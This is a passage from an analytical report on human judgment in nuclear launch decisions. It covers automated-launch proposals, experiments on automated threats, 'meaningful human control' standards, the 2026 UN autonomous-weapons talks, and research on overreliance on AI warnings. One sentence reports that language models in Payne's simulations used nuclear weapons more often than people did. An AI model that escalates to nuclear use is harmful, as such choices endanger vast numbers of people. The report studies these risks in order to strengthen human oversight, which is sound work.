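People with relevant experience are not always restrained. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, some groups could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system, and between 11 and 21 percent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

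These figures cannot predict what a president would do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies that found large differences between the public and political elites on nuclear issues, and neither a survey nor a game carries real consequences. The language models in Payne's simulations used nuclear weapons more often, but the scenarios were too different for a fair comparison.

If 40 percent of possible leaders would approve a particular strike, requiring three of them to agree would reduce the chance of approval to about 6 percent, provided they judged independently. They probably would not judge independently in an emergency conference, so the real benefit would be smaller. Even so, human hesitation is a better argument for giving several people a veto than for giving one president sole authority.

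### Where each reason puts a person

| Reason | Where people are needed | What would defeat the reason | Does better machine accuracy weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Upstream, with the sensor data | Reviewers who add more errors than they remove | Yes |
| Moral agency | Wherever a choice involves values, including the final order | A machine that is a moral agent, or a good argument that advance choices are enough | No |
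| Answerability | Anywhere they have enough knowledge and power | A way to hold someone responsible for an automated launch | No |
| Law | Assessing the attack and choosing the response | An agreed way for machines to judge necessity and proportionality | Partly |
| Legitimacy | The elected leader, at the end | An unelected leader, or a valid decision to delegate | No |
| Hesitation | At the final order or after it | Evidence that people rarely hold back | No |

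A promise that the president will give the final order provides legitimacy and leaves room for hesitation. It does little to catch errors, and it meets the legal requirements only if the president can rely on the assessment. A government that cites all six reasons should therefore also promise human judgment in the steps before that order.

### The case for an automated response

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposed that the United States consider automating its nuclear response, arguing that newer Russian and Chinese weapons would leave the president too little time to respond. One expert quoted in the paper thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, could hit its target six minutes after launch.

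They considered three other ways to deal with the shortage of time. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles that move by road or rail. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own weapons close enough to give an adversary equally little warning, in the hope of forcing arms control talks.

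Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response the president had already approved, and order forces to carry it out. Unlike Perimeter, which passed launch authority to an officer, it would choose the response itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) summarized the idea as giving AI control over the launch button.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI had failed many times and could not learn nuclear war by repeated practice, the way a program can learn the board game Go. They also said they cared more about getting the government to face the problem than about the choice of solution.

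*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) gives the president a larger role. A new president would study possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the preselected response that best fit the attack. In automatic mode, the system would match the attack to a preselected response and authorize the launch. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

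The strongest part of this proposal is the peacetime work. Lowther and McGiffin write that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president may face the decision without having practiced it. A choice made calmly a year earlier might involve more human judgment than a rushed approval. Manual mode would keep that benefit without letting a machine launch weapons. However, the earlier choice could also bias the president toward a plan that no longer made sense.

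Automatic mode is much harder to defend. Because an elected president would have chosen the responses, the president could still be answerable for them and they could keep some legitimacy. But nobody would have to judge whether the actual attack met the legal tests, and nobody would have a chance to hesitate unless the president switched the system off in time.

Lowther and McGiffin would guard against error by having several differently designed algorithms assess the same data. A person would step in if the algorithms disagreed. This would catch mistakes that only some of the algorithms made, but if they all made the same mistake, no person would review it.

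Automation also solves less of the time problem than it seems to. A faster decision doesn't help if sensors miss the attack, as they might with the stealthy cruise missiles that worry Lowther and McGiffin. They object that relying on a survivable force means accepting many American deaths in a first strike, but an automatic launch would not stop missiles already in flight. It might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, but its main value would be to deter the attack, and submarines that can survive and retaliate already provide much of that deterrence.

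### Do automated threats work better?

The Estonia experiments also tested whether automation could help a country coerce others. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) compare such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has a stronger reason to do so. An automated launch system might work the same way, since the risk of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching unless someone programmed it to take that risk into account.

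The researchers recorded their hypotheses before running the three experiments. In the scenario, set in 2030, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, a NATO member. In the ordinary version, people controlled the launch. In the automated version, Russian AI would launch as soon as warning systems detected NATO's action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

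In the two public experiments, each participant compared here saw one version. Participants in the first experiment read a sentence stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second experiment left out that sentence, which made the difference between the versions less stark. The members of Parliament (MPs) saw both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the ordinary one.

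| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | About 39% in both versions |
| Opposition to NATO using missiles or aircraft | Higher: 20% were strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant | Higher: support for using them was about 9 points lower |
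| Estimated risk of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

The results don't fit the theory well. Schwartz and Horowitz expected people to back down because they found an automated threat more believable. The second public sample found it more believable but was not clearly more willing to back down, while the MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable.

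Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. Alternatively, an unprecedented automated threat might have given them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The effect is also small in absolute terms, since nine points is about ten MPs in a sample of 117.

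An earlier comparison in the preprint suggests that an explicit nuclear threat may affect MPs more than automation does, so Putin could have gained most of the measured effect without building an automated system. The MPs first read a vague Russian warning that did not mention nuclear use. An explicit but human-controlled nuclear threat then raised their estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 3.6 points, and automating it added about another 0.6. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, the explicit threat added 0.39 and automation a further 0.18, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

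### Why a useful threat can be unwise

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz called the effects "meaningful but modest." They also pointed out that a real government would struggle to prove that it had automated its weapons, because it would not want to share the code and rivals would know that it had a reason to bluff. The experiments avoided this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz think even an uncertain claim could work if the target believed there was a reasonable chance it was true. If so, a government might get much of the benefit by pretending to have the system, which weakens the case for building it.

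A threat that deters more often can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose that after an ordinary threat, NATO has a 45 percent chance of intervening, and Putin has a 39 percent chance of launching if it does. The overall chance of nuclear use is about 18 percent. If automation makes intervention nine points less likely but guarantees a launch when it happens, the chance of nuclear use doubles to 36 percent. To keep the overall risk the same, automation would have to reduce the chance of intervention by about 27 points, three times the effect among MPs. These figures crudely treat survey answers as probabilities, and they leave out false alarms, which could cause a launch even if NATO stayed out.

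The experiments measured an advantage for the country making the threat, not for everyone affected by it. In this scenario, success would mean Russia kept Estonian territory. The International Court of Justice stated in its opinion that threatening force to take territory from another state is illegal, so the threat would be unlawful even if it worked. The advantage also might not last if NATO automated its own response, because then neither side could back down.

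A leader could try to reduce the danger by keeping a way to cancel the launch. The wording in the second public experiment did not rule this out, and participants still found the automated threat more believable. But a rival who knew the launch could be cancelled could hope that the leader would cancel it. The threat is credible largely because it removes the person who might hesitate or notice a mistake, so a government cannot have full credibility while keeping all the protection that person provides.

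The defensive case for automated launch is stronger. A country that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a first strike might deter one by guaranteeing retaliation. The Estonia experiments did not test this, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave it to future research. They recommend that nuclear-armed states make their forces better able to survive an attack, which would reduce the temptation to automate. They also favor a binding agreement against automated launch, though they accept that verifying it might be impossible. They advise NATO countries not to build such systems.

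## Meaningful human control, from autonomous weapons to nuclear use

A government that rejects automated launch still has to decide what its human decision-maker must know and be able to do. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have worked on the same problem for autonomous weapons, often under the name "meaningful human control." The standard requires more than a person's formal approval, but people disagree about what else.

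### Origins in the debate on autonomous weapons

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, recommended an immediate moratorium on weapons that would select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The same year, the British disarmament group Article 36 distinguished meaningful human control from perfunctory control. As Amoroso and colleagues summarize the group's view, who presses the button matters less than whether that person can understand the information behind the decision.

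Governments have discussed the subject since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes this 1980 treaty as a framework with five protocols, each for a category of weapons such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has tried to work out what a sixth protocol might contain. The group adopted its own phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control," and was still debating its meaning in September 2025 (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025).

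### Versions of the standard

According to Su and colleagues, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in 2015 that people should keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. Its 2021 position paper went further. As Amoroso and colleagues restate it, people must be able to assess whether a weapon can attack only legitimate military targets, and to step in when necessary. This requires limits on the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation. The 2021 paper did not use the words "meaningful human control," but the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement, urged governments to preserve it.

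The US Department of Defense instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander can exercise judgment when deciding to use a weapon and have no control over it afterward. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of judgment. It lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation, which makes sense for a military that has both missile defenses and bombers.

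The UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) draws on governments' submissions to list six things that people should retain, including sufficient information and the power to switch a system off. *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024), from Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, would require that a person can make a moral and legal judgment about an attack's effects.

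*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives a philosophical account based on guidance control, which ties responsibility to acting on one's own reasoning. Its "tracking" condition requires the whole system, including its people and machines, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts around it. Its "tracing" condition requires someone involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so an automated system could meet both, and having a human in the loop does not guarantee that a system will.

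### Testing one launch against each version

The president in the border-war example approved a strike because software had mistaken burning fuel depots for missile launches. The table applies each version to her decision.

| Version | Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross, 2015 | People control the selection and attack of targets | Pass | People had prepared the strikes, and she ordered one |
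| United States | Commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Unclear | The phrase sets no minimum |
| United Nations | Sufficient information about the system and the situation | Fail | Nobody told her about the simulated training data or a possible fire |
| | Judgment to the extent that the law of war requires | Fail | She could not weigh the strike's military value without knowing whether the missiles existed |
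| | Ability to limit tasks and targets | Pass | She could choose among the prepared responses |
| | Ability to limit duration, area and scale | Partial pass | She could pick a smaller strike, but could not limit a missile's flight |
| | Ability to change the mission | Before launch only | Nobody could redirect the missiles |
| | Ability to interrupt or deactivate | Before launch only | Nobody could recall them |
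| Stop Killer Robots | Moral and legal judgment about the effects | Partial pass | She could foresee deaths, but not that they would serve no purpose |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking | Fail | A fire and a real attack would have produced the same launch |
| | Tracing | Probably fail | Nobody clearly combined an understanding of the software with responsibility for the launch |

Her decision does well on the conditions about who chose the targets and ordered the attack, but badly on those about what she knew. Several governments told the UN that "nominal human input" is not enough, defining it as input that does not materially affect target selection or engagement. Although she had little more than nominal control, her input was not nominal by this definition, because nothing could launch without her approval.

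One mistake does not prove that a system ignores the facts, so the failure on tracking rests more on how the system would behave across all the situations it is likely to meet. Fires near missile bases are likely in a war, and the air force had removed the independent radar check that might have distinguished a fire from a launch. The ranking of responses also put saving missiles first, a priority the president might not have shared.

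The launch may fail the tracing condition. The engineers knew about the training data but may never have expected to answer for a nuclear war. The president knew she was answerable but did not understand the software, though she might count as being "in a position to understand" it if she could have asked for a briefing in peacetime. A government could meet the condition by appointing an official to study the model and answer for its use, but the president would still have seen the same false picture.

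### What carries over to nuclear weapons

Information, understanding, the ability to intervene and responsibility all matter for a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article on the costs and benefits of using AI in nuclear forces, warns that a leader who knows only what an automated system reports is technically in the loop but, like the president in the border war, has no other basis for a decision.

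The article also discusses a US false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a working warning computer. A realistic tape contains the data sensors would produce in a real attack, so an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Someone had to look beyond that data to see the mistake.

For a duty officer, understanding a system mostly means knowing when it is likely to be wrong. An officer who knew the model had never been tested on fuel fires could have questioned the 97 percent figure without knowing anything about neural networks.

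Ideas about responsibility for autonomous weapons also apply to nuclear use. A French defense ethics committee, quoted by Su and colleagues, wants clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions AI performs. Pakistan has proposed that countries set up bodies to oversee autonomous weapons, investigate incidents and provide redress. A similar body for nuclear forces could examine false alarms in peacetime.

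The ability to intervene applies to nuclear weapons only until launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile the way an operator might call off a drone. In Blair's timeline, that leaves about four and a half minutes to intervene after the president's order.

Limits on area and duration work poorly for nuclear missiles. They are useful for a weapon that searches for targets, because an operator may know that a valley is empty of civilians for the next hour but not for the next three days. A missile aimed at a fixed point doesn't search, and it arrives within about half an hour. Even a mistaken launch would therefore satisfy a limit of one aim point and 30 minutes. A time limit would be more useful for an automated system like Perimeter, where it could restrict how long leaders keep the system switched on. Limits on scale still matter, since a president can choose how many weapons to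 use.

Commanders can also learn from a conventional system because they use it repeatedly. If reviewers found errors in 100 of 1,000 typical cases, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate was between 8 and 12 percent, and they could restrict the system or stop using it. Nuclear warning crews gain experience from test launches and false alarms, but not from a large attack, so most of the checking has to happen before one occurs.

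### Extending the standard to advice

The president's software advised her but could not fire anything, so most proposed rules on autonomous weapons would not cover it. Amoroso and colleagues propose "extended" meaningful human control, which would cover decision-support systems. They adapt the Red Cross requirement to a different danger, that a machine will distort what people believe. Decision-makers would have to be able to assess whether the system's findings are true, form a considered judgment about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its information and advice.

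The border-war president fails the requirement at the start because she could not assess whether the missile tracks were real. But no president could examine radar data in seven minutes, so the requirement seems realistic only if several people share it. Warning officers would assess the findings, planners and lawyers would study each option's effects beforehand, and the president would learn their conclusions and how sure they were.

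Amoroso and colleagues propose three routes to this kind of control, beginning with design. Systems should present results in a form people can interpret, leave out irrelevant information, warn when people are likely to rely on the machine too much, and slow down high-stakes decisions. Slowing down makes sense in a crisis that lasts for days, but in an attack by submarine-launched missiles with a 15-minute flight, a mandatory pause would amount to a decision not to launch before impact. A government might accept that, but it should make the choice openly and in advance rather than leave it to whoever designs the display.

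Their second route is to define who is responsible for what when a system is designed, deployed and used. In the border-war example, one official might answer for the training data, another for the decision to install the model, and a third for each warning it produces. This would help with tracing, but a government could divide responsibility so finely that nobody answered for the overall result, even if everyone did their job. Somebody would need to be responsible for how the parts work together, including the loss of the independent radar check.

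The third route is training that teaches "reflective skepticism" as well as procedures. Amoroso and colleagues worry that marketing has given people exaggerated beliefs about AI's accuracy. They also cite research on "selective adherence," in which people accept a machine's advice when it confirms what they already believe. An officer who expects war might accept a model's warning of attack but reject its all-clear. Training would reach officers more easily than presidents, who, according to Lowther and McGiffin, do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises.

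Ideally, a multilateral treaty would codify these measures. The second-best option is to write them into national doctrines and military manuals, which might eventually lead to international norms. That looks more achievable, since a government could start without its rivals' consent. No one knows how much the three routes would improve a nuclear decision, because the case for them rests on reasoning and on evidence from other fields. Extra checks also take time, a point Amoroso and colleagues themselves make about early warning.

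### Objections to the vocabulary

Russia objects that "meaningful human control" has no clear definition in international law. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, summarized by the Arms Control Association, it opposed using the term in international agreements, along with "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability." But in the same comment, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI and held the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. That month, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical," according to Su and colleagues. The word "currently" leaves room for Russia's position to change.

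Russia is right that the term is unsettled. The UN report records that governments want further clarification and that at least one considers a single standard inappropriate. But a treaty can define its own terms, so the lack of a definition is a better reason to write one than to drop the idea. The law of armed conflict relies on proportionality, which has no agreed formula either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* similarly defends "meaningful" and "appropriate", arguing that even undefined, they direct attention to what the human is supposed to do.

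The United States has different objections. It has largely avoided the word "control" and told the UN that the aim is to ensure that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators. This wording works well for a drone that might hit the wrong vehicle, but it is less helpful for a nuclear warning. The president in the border war intended to launch, and the machines would have carried out that intention perfectly. Her deeper intention was presumably to strike only if her country was under attack, and the American wording does not specify which intention counts.

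Horowitz objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because, as Su and colleagues explain it, the phrase suggests that a person interacts with a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible in practice. On that reading, no ballistic missile has ever had a human in the loop. The objection applies less to nuclear pledges, which use the phrase for decisions and the steps around them, not for the missile's flight. It still points to a weakness in those pledges, because a person can approve something without judging it. In that respect, "human judgment" is a higher standard than the "in the loop" promise the United States makes for nuclear weapons, although Su and colleagues describe it as a lower one.

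Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object to any human control standard for nuclear use. In closed meetings, they worried it could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that such doubts led to the removal of the nuclear sentence from the US-led political declaration of 2023. A standard for how leaders decide does not make a strike lawful, and its drafters could say so in the text. But the worry helps explain why even governments that fear automated launch may not support a promise to prevent it.

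### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On September 4, 2026, the expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future agreement. It defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system." In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that this definition could cover a loose network of sensors and computers as well as a single machine. The group's chair said the wording meant much the same as earlier drafts, which had required the components to be functionally integrated.

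Late in the talks, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that the two countries' diplomats worked intensively on the text in the final 15 hours and deleted the demand that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The Post relied on anonymous sources, but the deletion matches Russia's earlier objection to those terms. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

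Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. The convention's review conference in November agreed only to hold talks aimed at regulating autonomous weapons by 2028, and opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether any rules will be binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

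These talks barely touch nuclear weapons. They take place under a treaty on conventional weapons, and a bracketed phrase in the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have limited the definition to that treaty's scope. The definition would also exclude the border-war launch, because the president's approval counts as human intervention. A fully automated nuclear response comes closer, since sensors, computers and missiles would operate together without anyone's approval. Even then, a government could argue that planners had selected the targets rather than the machine.

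In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system, and some countries without nuclear weapons have raised the danger of autonomous nuclear weapons at the UN. Su and colleagues suggest discussing human control of nuclear weapons separately from the talks on autonomous weapons, function by function, perhaps starting with a study under the Conference on Disarmament or the General Assembly's First Committee. A separate forum could cover warnings and advice, which the Geneva definition leaves out. The nuclear-armed states would need to take part, but none of them voted for the Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command.

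## Making machine warnings open to challenge

A government can make its own warnings easier to question without a treaty. Contestability is the degree to which a person can examine, challenge and overturn a machine's output in the time available. To contest a warning, an officer would need access to the underlying data, a statement of how uncertain the assessment is, an alternative explanation, an independent source, the authority to mark the assessment as doubtful, and protection from punishment for doing so.

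The officer would start with information that software has already processed. In the American system, as Saltini and colleagues describe it, software classifies initial alerts against preset thresholds, predicts where missiles would land, and flags the most urgent information. Analysts verify the results, but because time is short, software does much of the calculation. The table shows how an officer could challenge a warning under those conditions. The times are rough guesses for a well-designed display.

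| What the officer needs | What the officer does during an alert | Time | What others must do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying data | Watches the infrared footage and looks at the unfiltered radar data | 20–30 seconds | Keep the raw data next to the processed version |
| Stated uncertainty | Reads the probability and what it rests on | 5–10 seconds | Test the model on known launches and known false alarms |
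| Rival explanation | Compares the signal with the likeliest harmless cause | 15–30 seconds | List harmless causes and how each would look |
| Independent source | Checks a sensor whose data has not passed through the model, or phones a sensor site | 10 seconds on screen, up to 3 minutes by phone | Keep the processing separate |
| Authority to express doubt | Attaches a mark and a one-line reason to the warning | 10 seconds | Stop anyone further along from deleting the mark |
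| Protection | Nothing | None | Write a rule that covers honest doubts |

If everything is on one display, the checks take 60 to 90 seconds, which fits within the three minutes between detection and the confidence report in Blair's timeline. A long phone call could push the total past four minutes.

American warning teams already report "no", "medium" or "high" confidence, so they can express doubt. But a confidence level without a reason gives the next person nothing to check. A report of "medium, because the heat sources are not moving" would let someone else check the same footage and disagree.

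The rival explanation is the hardest part to do well. One method is to assign a colleague to argue that the alarm is false, but *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue for points they did not believe. It also describes an experiment in which a language model playing this role improved a team's decisions under some conditions. A list of harmless causes, written in advance by people who have studied past false alarms, would probably be quicker to use and easier to trust in a warning center.

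### The same alert on two displays

In the border-war example, suppose that a captain in the warning center has three minutes to report on the three plumes.

Her first display shows a red box that reads "attack, three missiles, 97 percent," with one button to confirm and another to reject. She is uneasy because nobody has reported unusual activity at the missile fields. She phones the radar site, where the operator also sees three tracks, because his screen shows the same model's output. Half her time is gone. She could still reject the warning, but she has no reason she could write down, so she confirms it.

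The second display starts with 20 seconds of infrared footage and no verdict. She types "three bright spots, not moving." Then the 97 percent appears, with a note that it comes from simulated attacks and that nobody has tested the model on fuel fires. Below it is the unfiltered radar data, in which older software finds no tracks. The display also lists a fire as the most likely harmless cause, with a reminder that a fire stays in place, while a missile would have climbed many kilometers by now. She watches the footage again. After 100 seconds she marks the assessment as doubtful and gives her reasons.

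The warning still reaches the president on time, but now the aide reads out both the 97 percent figure and the captain's note that the heat sources have not moved and the raw radar data is empty. The president has a reason to wait and can ask someone to check for fires.

The captain's job is easy in this example because a stationary fire doesn't look like a missile in the footage. Sunlight on high clouds, the suspected cause of the 1983 alarm, might have been harder to recognize.

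### What happens when AI explains itself

A designer might expect a written explanation to help the captain as much as the footage does. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 320 people recruited online, who predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation written by a language model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

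The explanations did not make people more accurate. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase in following the AI across the explanation groups came from cases where the AI was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down. A warning officer given explanations like these could lose time and become worse at spotting errors.

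Explanations work better on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic problems and an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw only its answer scored 48.5 percent, while those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5 percent. Even the second group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

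In visual puzzles, however, explanations raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. The results probably differ because people can check an argument about a logic problem line by line against the text, but cannot easily check a description of a pattern that way. An officer studying infrared footage has a task closer to the visual puzzles.

People also look at the evidence less when they have an explanation to read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with up to five minutes for each. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict and rated them the most useful source of information, but they used them less often when the AI gave a written explanation. In a question-answering task in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, explanations that cited specific evidence increased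 appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12 percent. For a missile warning, a caption such as "compare the position of the plume in these two frames" would therefore probably work better than a paragraph arguing that the plume is a missile.

### Confidence scores

People can learn to correct for an overconfident machine with enough practice. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's confidence score to judge whether it was right, and told them the correct answer after each of 50 rounds. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 87 percent in the last ten. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 percent of participants failed to adapt.

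Confidence scores help less when the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for people. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence advice more often, but their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. Similarly, a strange flash that a model cannot classify confidently may also confuse an officer. In another study the paper summarizes, hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

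Evidence is mixed on whether information about uncertainty improves decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work of their own in which it did. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to analyze the same experiment as Warren and colleagues, participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, whichever explanation they saw.

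### Does it help to decide first?

The captain's second display made her record her own impression before it showed the machine's verdict. Researchers call this design cognitive forcing, and it should limit anchoring. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that some earlier studies found it reduced overreliance.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no overall benefit from requiring physicians to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Forty-eight physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings with help from an AI they believed was 96 percent accurate. Its accuracy actually fell from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to zero in the last ten. Half of the physicians had to answer before seeing the AI's answer.

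By the last ten recordings, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52 percent of the time, while those who saw it from the start were right 65 percent of the time. Their first answers had not become less accurate, so they were abandoning correct judgments for wrong ones. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI. Before the researchers asked directly about changes, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the system was getting worse.

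This result is discouraging for anyone relying on the captain's first impression. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, supports the same conclusion. When participants received AI feedback after making an initial diagnosis, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points if the feedback was right and fell by 4.8 points if it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

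The form of the exercise may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which used a writing task, people who had to examine the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, while those who worked through "what if" questions missed the most. A warning display might therefore work better if it asked "what would have to be true for this to be an attack?" instead of asking only for a first guess, though a writing task gives only indirect evidence about how people judge attack warnings.

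### How close are these studies to a warning center?

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who had little at stake and worked alone. Warning officers are trained, work with colleagues and can telephone others. Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced.

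The most realistic study also had the most encouraging results. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, patient charts and a researcher playing a nurse. The physicians stopped 83 percent of the AI's unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse followed a script to try to talk them out of their decision, they changed the dose only 5 percent of the time.

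However, the unsafe advice involved extreme doses that a trained physician could recognize from experience, and the physicians were not rushed. No warning officer has experienced a large nuclear attack. Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians showed that they did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognized the bad advice from what they already knew, so displaying raw data does not guarantee that anyone will consult it.

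Time pressure would probably make officers rely even more on a machine's warning. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the weight participants gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry. The AIs in the laboratory studies often made mistakes, in some cases half the time, and several studies gave immediate feedback. Officers whose warning model had been right for years would have much less reason to be alert.

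The studies support giving officers evidence they can check more strongly than they support giving them explanations or making them guess first. None tested a complete arrangement like the captain's second display. The Federation of American Scientists workshop called for more psychological research on how people react to different ways of presenting information, with and without AI.

### Labels that survive a summary

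An officer who wants to check a claim also needs to know where it came from. The disclosure rule that Shanahan proposed for generative AI in nuclear assessments would help. When he wrote in September 2025, he considered language models too brittle and opaque for this kind of intelligence analysis. Models have improved since then, but disclosure still matters because even a good model's claim may need checking.

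A label at the top of a document is easy to lose, since the next analyst may copy one sentence without it. If each writer keeps the label 90 percent of the time, it has a 59 percent chance of surviving five rounds of summarizing. It would last longer if software attached it to the claim itself and copied it into every later version.

For the Chinese ship, the label might have read "cargo identified by a chatbot from signals intelligence and public data; no person has checked this." A later writer could shorten the report, but any conclusion that relied on the claim would have to keep the label. Only someone who had examined the original intelligence could change the label, and they would have to add their name. The label should also identify the original chatbot answer, so that readers don't mistake two reports based on it for two independent sources.

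An analyst could avoid the label by retyping a claim, although supervisors could check for this by comparing reports with records of chatbot use. If correcting a sentence's grammar also triggered a label, nearly every report would have one and readers would stop noticing. The rule should therefore distinguish software that changed the wording from software that supplied a fact. It should also cover more than generative AI. In the earlier example of fuel trucks mistaken for missile launchers, an image-recognition model made the error, but Shanahan's rule would have flagged only the language model's summary.

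Labels can also make people too suspicious. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a text lowered their trust in it. They also cite a study in which persistent disclaimers helped people judge when to rely on AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI rather than a person. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

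### When doubt is costly

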